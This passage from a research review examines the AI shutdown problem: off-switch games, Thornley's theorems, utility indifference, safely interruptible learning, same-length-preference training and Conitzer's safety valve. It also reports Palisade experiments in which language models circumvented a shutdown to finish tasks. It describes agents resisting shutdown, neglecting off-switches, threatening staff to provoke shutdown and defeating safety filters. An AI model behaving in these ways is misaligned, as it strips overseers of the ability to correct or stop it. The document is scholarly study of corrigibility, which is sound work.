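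Neth (2025) raises two further problems in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An agent might not value learning, in which case the human's answer gives it no reason to wait. And an agent that does value learning might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences.

### A plus sign instead of a minus

The guarantee also depends on the developers having described the problem correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested what happens if they make a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns a person's goals while trying to serve them.)

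Carey's agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In nine cases out of ten, the agent has the right formula and can learn from the human's advice which action to take. In the tenth, it has the wrong formula, 2 + 52θ, and values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it about θ.

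The wrong formula and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of games, and the human loses 50 each time. This lowers her average result by 2.5, and she can gain at most 2 in any game, so she would be better off without the machine.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the agent treats the command as evidence about θ, because the faulty agent still calculates that it should continue. Carey then hard-coded the agent to obey the command, so the human could ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent did something else. The human gained 1 in the nine out of ten cases where the agent had the right formula and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But when Carey gave the faulty agent a way to avoid the situation where it could receive the command, the agent did so, and the average fell below zero again.

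An off-switch has to work when every other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on any of them. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could verify rigorously and that would work even if the rest of the program contained serious errors. The agent should also have no incentive to damage or remove the module. The proof methods described earlier seem well suited to verifying the module, but not the agent's incentives.

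### When the system knows more than the human

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept a perfectly rational human with the same goal as the agent. In their main example, she wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent doesn't, but it knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

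| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 with version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

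They do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the best agent doesn't ask the human half the time, even though she is rational and has exactly the same goal as the agent.

The obvious remedy is to let the agent tell her which type of code it has. She could then make the right choice every time, and always waiting would be worth (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, the agent can always leave the decision to the human if she knows everything it knows, but it never needs to ask her if it knows everything she knows. The second result is worrying for very capable systems, which might know more than their operators about nearly everything.

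Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent wait for her less often. Garber and colleagues added a third version of the operating system, 1.1. When the human could see only the first digit of the version number, the agent did best by always waiting. When she could see the whole number, the best plan was for the agent to run one type of code without asking, and the average result rose from 1 to 4/3. In other games in the paper, allowing the agent one more possible message makes it switch from always waiting to almost never waiting.

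An agent that skips a question because this makes the human better off may still be a concern. Garber and colleagues argue that the numbers in a model may leave out some of what people care about, possibly including staying in control. They also found that extra information can make the result worse if the human doesn't consider what she can learn from the agent's decision to ask. An agent could then have a reason to keep her less informed. The games are small and invented, and the paper doesn't establish how often such situations arise in practice, but they show that sharing the human's goals isn't enough to make an agent always defer to her.

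### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game gives the agent a particular kind of goal. Thornley instead asked which agents would interfere with a shutdown button whatever their goals. His shutdown problem, which builds on a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects the two approaches by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game between an AI assistant and a human.)

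Thornley proved three theorems using the conditions below. A "prospect" is anything the agent might face, such as a 30% chance of one future and a 70% chance of another.

| Condition | In plain words | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | Adding or removing other options doesn't change which of two prospects the agent prefers. | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | 1, 2, 3 |
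| Backward induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now. | 1 |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | The agent cares about what happens, but not about whether it tampered with the button along the way. | 1 |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference. | 1 |
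| Better chances | If the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A instead of B. | 1 |
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two prospects: it prefers one, or finds them exactly equal. | 2, 3 |
| Pareto indifference | Two futures are equally good if the agent achieves as much at every step and shuts down at the same time. | 3 |
| Patience | The agent will sometimes give up something now for more later. | 3 |

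By the first theorem, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will act on that preference. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the agent prefers to stay on, trying to prevent a press raises its chance of staying on from 50% to 90%, so it reliably does so. If it prefers to be off, it reliably tries to cause a press. Earlier proofs applied only to agents that maximize expected utility, whereas this one covers any agent that meets the six conditions.

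An agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down would avoid this result, but the second theorem shows that such indifference is rare in useful agents. If an agent is indifferent between A and B, then anything it prefers to A it also prefers to B. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long life. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it will prefer one of the two lives and may have a reason to interfere with the button.

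According to the third theorem, patient agents will sometimes give up a lot to interfere, even though interfering usually takes time and effort. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, as any reasonably patient agent should, and is indifferent between shutting down tomorrow and spending tomorrow discovering nothing before it shuts down. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow and discover 101 facts instead. More patient agents will sacrifice more. Developers want agents that work on long projects to be patient, so the theorem suggests a conflict between making agents useful and making them easy to shut down.

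The theorems are thought to make the problem hard because designers can be sure that an agent won't interfere with shutdown only if they know it violates at least one of the conditions, and most of the conditions seem sensible. An agent that violated backward induction couldn't think even one step ahead, and an agent that didn't care about better chances would be useless in an uncertain world. Thornley found no condition that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that keeps it safe to shut down.

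The most natural assumption to drop is that the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button, since developers could train it to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. An agent can stop people from pressing a button in many ways, including with misleading arguments, and one trained against some of these might learn to avoid only those. Its aversion might also be too weak to stop it when tampering offers an unusually good chance to achieve its goals. He thinks it may be more promising to drop completeness, so that the agent can't rank being shut down later against being shut down sooner. The next section describes how that would work.

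### Would the agent want to stay on?

Thornley's theorems apply equally to agents that want to stay on and agents that want to shut down. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that agents that want to stay on could be much more common. They assumed that a trained agent behaves perfectly in every situation it met in training, and that all the reward functions consistent with this behaviour are equally likely. In a new situation, any reward function that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for one of the ways of staying on. If there are many ways to stay on and the agent is patient, most of these functions will favour staying on.

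In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad says this greatly understates how informative training is. Someone who first comes across an unattended albino snake will probably not steal it, because she has already learned that stealing is wrong. Giving her more options for what to do with the snake hardly changes that. Language models also learn general ideas that they apply to new cases, so a model that has learned to honour requests to stop may honour one in an unfamiliar situation.

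He also objects that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has found but drops it when told to. A request can change an agent's beliefs about what will happen if it continues, and an agent that values people's wishes may also dislike ignoring a request regardless of the consequences.

The tax example shows how large the first effect can be. Of every 100 changes like this one, 90 are good and 10 are bad. A human who errs 10% of the time will stop nine of the bad ones and nine of the good ones. Her order to stop therefore raises the chance that the change is bad from 10% to 50%. This lowers the expected value of going ahead from 7 to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, which gives the agent a reason to obey. If her error rate were 2/11, going ahead after the order would be worth zero, which gives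 the same limit of about 18% as before.

The reply works only if the agent cares about what people want. An agent that values only passing tests learns nothing relevant from a request to stop, and neither does Carey's agent with the wrong sign. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but he thinks they are much less likely to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His dog, he writes, is often disobedient but "will not eat me". This is a reasonable challenge to confident predictions of disaster, but an engineer designing an off-switch still has to plan for cases in which the agent's values have gone badly wrong.

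### Are present models planners of this kind?

All of these arguments concern agents that have fairly stable preferences and choose actions for their consequences. Thorstad notes in his paper on power-seeking that it "may not be obvious" that AI systems fit this description. A language model doesn't calculate V_on and V_off before each step, and its instructions can change its apparent goal from one hour to the next.

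Thornley replies to part of this worry that an agent need only act as if it had beliefs and preferences. MuZero acts as if it knows that a rook is worth more than a knight, whatever happens inside it. When he wrote, language models sometimes produced statements that they wanted to avoid shutdown because it would stop them from achieving their goals. But a model can produce such statements without consistently acting on them, and the theorems require consistent preferences.

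A system doesn't have to be a planner to resist a shutdown, though. Conitzer points out that a language model's prompt is only one influence on its output. He imagines a model that has learned to complete every objective it receives. If its users tell it to shut down quickly, and to do another task only if it can't do so, it might delay the shutdown until it has finished that task. The billing agent could do something similar simply because its training rewarded finished jobs.

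The two explanations lead to different predictions. A planner should resist more when it has more to lose from being shut down, and less when interfering would have worse consequences for it. Rewording the request should make little difference as long as the meaning stays the same. If the resistance comes from a habit of finishing tasks, a clearer instruction might remove it.

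## Can a system be built that does not mind being switched off?

An agent has a reason to interfere with its off-switch only if it expects a shutdown to make things better or worse by its own standards. Several researchers have therefore tried to design agents that are indifferent to being shut down, or even welcome it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues named the wider aim in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, doesn't deceive them, and repairs its safety mechanisms or at least reports that they are broken. It also builds new systems only if they are corrigible too.

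A more obvious approach is to leave the agent's goal unchanged and add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the switch. Soares and colleagues rejected this because the agent would still gain by avoiding a shutdown, and would search for ways to do so that the penalties didn't cover. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

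### Paying the agent for its lost work

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would first take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI value its own destruction exactly as much as success, so that taking control would be extra trouble for no gain. The designers would need access to the AI's utility function but wouldn't have to understand it.

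Soares and colleagues turned this into a small model. The agent takes an action a, and then people either press the shutdown button or don't. If nobody presses it, the agent's utility is U_N, its ordinary goal. If somebody does, its utility is U_S + f(a), where U_S rewards shutting down and f(a) is a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press.

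Suppose the billing agent expects its work to be worth 100 if nobody presses the button. After a press, U_S gives it 10 for shutting down tidily and 0 for carrying on. The correction is 100 − 10 = 90. Shutting down is worth 10 + 90 = 100 and ignoring the button is worth 0 + 90 = 90, so the agent shuts down. Before a press, it expects 100 whether or not the button will be pressed. If disabling the button took time worth 2, an agent that disabled it would expect 98 in both cases, because the correction would fall to 88, so the agent leaves the button alone.

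The agent has to recalculate the correction as its prospects change. Otherwise, an agent that started out indifferent would have a new reason to stay on if it won the lottery. The calculation is also undefined if the agent becomes certain that one of the two cases can't happen, because the average for that case is then zero divided by zero. Armstrong therefore preferred to tie the explosives to something like a quantum measurement, whose outcome the agent couldn't settle in advance.

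### Why nobody looks after the switch

Soares and colleagues proved that, until someone presses the button, this agent behaves exactly like one that has only its ordinary goal and is certain that nobody will ever press it. The agent therefore has no motive to fight over the button, but it also gains nothing from a working one.

Suppose the billing agent writes a helper program to share the work. Giving the helper an off-switch takes a little time, so the final result is worth 99 instead of 100. Without an off-switch, the helper would keep running after a shutdown, which scores −1,000 under U_S.

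| | Helper with an off-switch | Helper without one |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody does | 10 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The correction fully offsets the disaster, so the agent leaves out the switch to gain a single point. It would do the same if the disaster were a million times worse. In the paper's example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when the button is pressed. The same reasoning applies to maintenance, so the agent won't accept any inconvenience to repair an existing switch either.

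The agent may also press its own button after bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the correction would give it 10 after tails as well, and the agent would expect 10 either way. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press the button.

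Soares and colleagues thought the agent might avoid the coin problem by considering what would have happened if the switch had not been pressed, instead of averaging over the cases in which it is not pressed. They found the agent's neglect of the switch harder to fix, because the balancing itself causes it. Armstrong's version of the method avoids this neglect, but that agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

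Carey tested a cruder version, which gives the agent a reward equal to what it expects at the moment when people can press the button. The agent can still do better by never reaching that moment, or by turning itself into an agent with no button.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) collects several related techniques. One of their aims is "effective disbelief", in which an agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. That seems reasonable for an event that people control completely, but it is less suitable for a shutdown button, which has to keep working for years on systems that the agent may be rebuilding.

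### Learning as if interruptions never happened

Many agents learn by trial and error and have no written utility function to correct. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how interruptions affect what such agents learn. Its example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it receives no reward. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside even though its owners wanted the boxes brought in.

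Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in situation s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The important part is "max", which picks the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the robot takes it. A related method called Sarsa instead uses the action the robot takes next.

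Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and being shut down is worth 0. Ignoring the discount γ, Q-learning counts going outside as worth 1 every time, even in the rain. Sarsa counts it as 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so its estimate settles at about 0.5, below the 0.6 for staying in.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa has it after a simple change. The proof for Q-learning requires a finite environment in which the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Interruptions must also be somewhat random at first, so that they don't stop the agent from exploring.

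*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to other methods and other ways of overriding an agent. One version of Sarsa ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. This counts against earlier researchers' suggestion that the difference depends on whether a method learns about the behaviour the agent is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about some better behaviour, as Q-learning does.

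| Learning method | What it learns from | What it learns to do about interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action available | Ignore them |
| Sarsa, first version | The next action the agent itself would choose | Ignore them |
| Sarsa, second version | The next action that takes place, even if people forced it | Avoid situations that lead to them, for example by disabling a switch in advance |
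| Evolution strategies and similar searches | Only the total reward | Avoid those situations, and also get round an interruption as it happens |

The last row has a precedent in an experiment cited by Langlois and Everitt, in which a learning agent found inputs that defeated the filter meant to block its dangerous actions. Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback, since an agent that doesn't account for changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

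Developers often train language models by scoring a whole attempt at a task, which seems closer to the last row than to the first. A company might try to solve this by throwing away every interrupted attempt, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. If people mostly interrupt attempts that are going wrong, the model will never learn that those attempts were bad.

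A larger gap is that the guarantee covers only what an agent learns from the interruptions themselves. Orseau and Armstrong showed that even an ideal agent, one that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. So an agent can plan and still be safe in this sense, as long as its plans don't take the switch into account. But a language model learns about off-switches from its training text, before anyone interrupts it. If the billing agent finds an email about the company's plan to switch it off at five o'clock, it can work out what this means for its unfinished tests, and no choice of update rule will remove that information.

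### No preference about when to stop

Thornley drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of futures. His agent would have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The billing agent would prefer a one-hour run that ends with 40 tests passing to a one-hour run that ends with 30. But it would have no preference between either of these and a 20-minute run, whatever that run achieved.

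An agent can lack a preference between two options without finding them exactly equal. Someone may be unable to rank careers in law and medicine, even if the law career paid an extra £100 a year. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made law preferable. Thornley's second theorem limits only exact equality, so an agent that can't rank short and long lives can lack a preference in all 36 pairs of his fact-finding example.

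A POST agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, so when offered both, it picks one at random and then does the best it can within that length.

Real agents face uncertain shutdown times, so they need a rule for gambles as well. Thornley proved that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to a property he calls Neutrality: the agent never pays a cost to move probability from one shutdown time to another. More precisely, if X and Y can lead to the same set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

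Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summed over the possible lengths l,

where u(X | l) is the value of X if the run turns out to have length l. The chances of the different lengths don't appear in the formula.

Suppose the billing agent has an equal chance of a 20-minute run, worth 40, and a 60-minute run, worth 100. Disabling the switch would take time and so reduce each value by 5, but it would raise the chance of the longer run to 90%.

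| | Leave the switch | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a 20-minute run | 40 | 35 |
| Value of a 60-minute run | 100 | 95 |
| Chance of the longer run | 50% | 90% |
| Expected value | 70 | 89 |
| Sum over lengths | 140 | 130 |

An ordinary agent disables the switch because doing so scores 89, against 70 for leaving it alone. A neutral agent leaves the switch alone because that option scores 140 and disabling it scores only 130. The neutral agent behaves rather like a person who is certain that she cannot change her chance of dying at any given moment, and who gets on with her work.

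### A reward for choosing at random

An ordinary reward teaches an agent to pick whatever scores best, so training for POST needs an unusual one. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) and tested it on simple agents in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from square to square collecting coins. The board has a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same board many times, and in round i it gets

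λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

for a coin of value c. Here m is the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how often it has chosen this length in earlier rounds, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m means that the best short run and the best long run start out equally rewarding. The first factor then reduces the reward for any length the agent has been choosing too often.

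Suppose that λ is 0.9, that there are two possible lengths, and that the agent has chosen the long run in every earlier round. If it always collects the best coins for the length it picks, its rewards are:

| Round | Another long run | A short run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.17 |

An agent that remembered earlier rounds would alternate between lengths. The training hides those rounds from the agent, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and play well within whichever it chooses.

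*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to neural networks and tested them on boards they had never seen. Its measure of neutrality is 0 if an agent always chooses the same length, about 0.75 if it splits its choices 79–21 between two lengths, and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, while the DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 with two training algorithms. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The researchers hadn't expected this advantage, and they suspect that random choices stop agents from memorising the training boards.

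They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such boards. In 100 test questions, the model could influence a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight and raised its expected reward. It did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after DReST training.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a bigger experiment on two larger models, with 2,048 training questions about many kinds of tasks. Some of the test questions resembled the training questions. Others offered the model a gamble like the one in the billing example, in which influencing the shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for every length.

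| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions where influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The results on gambles are more interesting because the models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes. They seem to have learned something more general than picking at random, which would have moved Llama's 41.8% up towards 50%. In control questions, Qwen tended to influence the shutdown when this improved the score for every length, as the theory predicts. Llama had become less likely to do so even then, so it had learned a cruder rule.

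The researchers measured the probability the models gave to each answer on multiple-choice questions, and did not let the models act. The average chance of interfering was also 30%, well above zero. The results still show that ordinary training methods can produce this odd pattern of preferences in a language model, which was far from obvious beforehand.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's main criticism, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is that the experiments' measure of usefulness is misleading. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent always presses the delay button and gets 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet both get a full usefulness score because each collects everything available for the length it chose. The neutral agent's loss has no upper limit, because it grows with the value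 of the long-run coin. If that coin is worth 1,000, the neutral agent averages 501 instead of 1,000.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man deciding whether to pay his taxes. The man reasons that he will either go to jail or he won't, and that in both cases he would be richer if he didn't pay, so he shouldn't pay. He overlooks that paying changes his chance of going to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores the effect of its actions on how long it runs.

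The comparison is accurate, but here the mistake is deliberate. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be a more natural measure, but reply that an agent trained to maximise them would have to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they want to avoid. If the billing agent needs another hour, a person can give it one. The drawback is more troubling when a run ends by accident. A neutral agent wouldn't spend a minute freeing up disk space to prevent a crash if the only benefit was a longer run. Its designers would have to treat crashes differently from shutdowns, or give other software the job of preventing crashes.

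Neutrality also rules out interfering with shutdown only when the agent has to give something up to do it. When the trained Qwen model could influence the shutdown without giving anything up, it was close to indifferent, as the theory predicts, so it might still interfere. Almost any real interference takes some time or effort, but the amount could be tiny, so neutrality would protect the off switch only if the agent were sensitive to very small losses.

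Helpers are a problem here too. A reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents if doing so helps at every possible length. It argues that the easiest agent to create is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide its actions. That is somewhat better than utility indifference, where the agent drops the switch to save a single point. But the billing agent's helper might be a short program rather than a copy.

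Language models are also bad at choosing at random. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that leading models often fail to sample even from simple distributions. For example, they tend to make C the right answer when asked to write a multiple-choice question. The DReST results suggest that training can correct this for a single choice between labelled options. It may be harder to correct in a model that reasons at length before choosing, since the model could reason its way to the same answer every time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity* also found that models are good at transforming a random number once they have one, so the surrounding software might supply it.

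### Making shutdown the goal

The remaining approach is to make the agent prefer being off. The simplest example is a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues, described in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024). The agent receives a negative reward for every moment it runs and zero when it is off. If it knows its environment, it never resists shutdown, but it also never does any work because it shuts down as soon as it can.

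The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed an agent whose only goal is to shut down. It can't reach the shutdown button itself, but people press the button in return for a finished task. Conitzer developed this into a "safety valve", in which the agent either is promised shutdown in exchange for reasonable work or has shutdown as its primary goal and useful work as a fallback. An agent too weak to reach the button does its job, while one strong enough to be dangerous reaches it and switches itself off.

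The agent would run inside two sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, reliable shutdown button just beyond it. Every ability that worries the designers should give the agent a quick way to shut itself down. For instance, they could set up a public website and tell the agent that visiting it triggers the shutdown, so that an agent with free access to the internet could switch itself off at once. To guard against manipulation, they could include puzzles about what other people are thinking that trigger the shutdown when solved. Solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person.

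Conitzer's design has a similar purpose to Bostrom's tripwires, but an AI may try to avoid those, whereas the agent in Conitzer's design is trying to find its tripwire. OpenAI needs monitors to catch a model that has reached the internet, but a model in Conitzer's design would stop itself.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never build a dangerous AI, under four assumptions:

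- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and the last may be the hardest to believe. A company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. He also worries about a system that works well for years, until hospitals and banks depend on it, and then solves the puzzle. He suggests exits that an AI finds either straight away or never.

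The agent's definition of "off" also needs care. An agent with the goal of making certain it stays off might build other systems to keep it off, or wreck the world around it. If it is running machinery on a building site, it isn't clear whether a proper shutdown means stopping everything at once or spending days making the site safe. Soares and colleagues raised that difficulty for any agent with a shutdown goal.

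### Would it provoke people into switching it off?

People normally switch a system off because it is behaving badly. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent that values shutdown too highly, and can't press the shutdown button itself, might therefore do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it.

Suppose the billing agent values being shut down at 100 and a full day's good work at 1, and it can't get out of the inner sandbox. If it works normally, there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off today, so the expected value of its day is about 2. If it sends the finance director a message threatening to delete the accounts, the chance rises to 60% and the expected value to about 60. The agent sends the message because useful work is only its fallback.

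The promise works better. If the company promises to switch the agent off at the end of each good day, and the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that it will, honest work is worth 95 and the threat still only 60. But Conitzer also wants the agent to shut down quickly, since a patient one could do a lot of damage while arranging its shutdown. Suppose the agent is impatient enough that a shutdown loses 10% of its value with each hour of waiting. After an eight-hour day, the promise is worth 95 × 0.9⁸, or about 41, so the agent again does better by making the threat.

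Conitzer proposes to deal with manipulation by providing an easier way out. He suggests that any AI able to manipulate people could perhaps get one of them to visit the website. That may be true of subtle manipulation, but frightening people takes very little skill. If every agent able to write a threatening message must have an easier exit, nearly all of today's language models would take the exit and do no work.

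A threat from this agent is easy to deal with because the agent only wants someone to press the button. If the company always does so immediately, the agent never has a reason to go beyond threats, and the worst result is a system that is constantly off. But if staff get tired of this and start ignoring the threats, only real damage will get the agent what it wants. The worry therefore seems justified, but the first sign of trouble should be a useless product, which gives the company a chance to abandon the design before anything worse happens.

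### How precisely would a developer have to train the goal?

Utility indifference requires the most precision. It works with any ordinary goal, even a badly flawed one, but the correction has to match that goal closely. In the first billing example, the correction should be 90. If training produced 87 instead, staying on would be worth 3 more than shutting down, and an agent that could cut the chance of a button press by 20 percentage points would give up as much as 0.6 in utility to do so. At 93, it would give up the same amount to raise the chance by 20 points. Soares and colleagues note that a near match may be enough when interfering is difficult, but the easier interference becomes, the closer the match has to be. More capable agents will probably find it easier. Nobody yet knows how to read the utility function of a language model, if it has one, so nobody can calculate the correction.

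With safely interruptible learning, the developer chooses an update rule, and no one has to specify a goal about shutdown. The proof covers any reward within its limits. But the developer must ensure that the agent never learns about the switch in some other way, which is unrealistic for a system trained on much of the internet.

For a safety valve, the size of the reward for shutting down matters less than whether the agent ranks shutdown above its other goals. It has to do so at exactly the moment when it becomes capable of something new, and developers can't test for that moment in advance. Training that usually rewards finished work could easily teach the agent to rank finishing its work above shutting down.

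Same-length preferences leave the most room for error. An agent that picks the long run 60% of the time still has no firm preference for it, and Cullen and colleagues say a rough estimate of m is enough for the reward. Developers can also see how long each run lasted, so they can reward the right behaviour accurately, which is much harder with honesty or kindness. Thornley expects the condition to carry over well to new situations because it is simple. The researchers haven't yet compared it with other conditions, and they plan to test it next on agents that use computers and websites.

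## What do present models do when told to stop?

The best-known experiment on whether current language models stop when told to comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published the results in September 2025. They gave thirteen models a series of easy maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut down the model's machine, so a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish the problems. Palisade counted a model as resisting only if it got past the shutdown and went on to later problems.

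In the first version, the models had no instructions about what to do in a shutdown. Ukranews reports that eight of the thirteen models prevented it at least once in 1,000 attempts, and that Grok 4 did so in 92.6% of its attempts. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives a range of 88% to 95% for the three most capable models, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 usually allowed the shutdown.

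Those high rates are not very surprising, since the models were told to finish the problems but were not told to accept a shutdown. When Palisade asked them in the user's message to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A clearer request, to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Palisade told Grok 4 that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

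*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that most models resisted more when Palisade moved the instruction to the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions. This happened even though developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message. The effect of placement may explain a conflict between published figures. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that firmer wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%, which fits the results above only if the firmer wording was in the system prompt.

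### Was the instruction ambiguous?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the models had two conflicting orders and no rule for choosing between them. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored it more strictly, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including when the model first tried to hand in its finished answers. They ran each version 1,000 times.

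| What Gemini 2.5 Pro had been told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown came before all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown came after it had finished the task | 100% |

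The clearer wording also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. (Zero failures in n runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, so 500 clean runs still allow a rate of 0.6%.)

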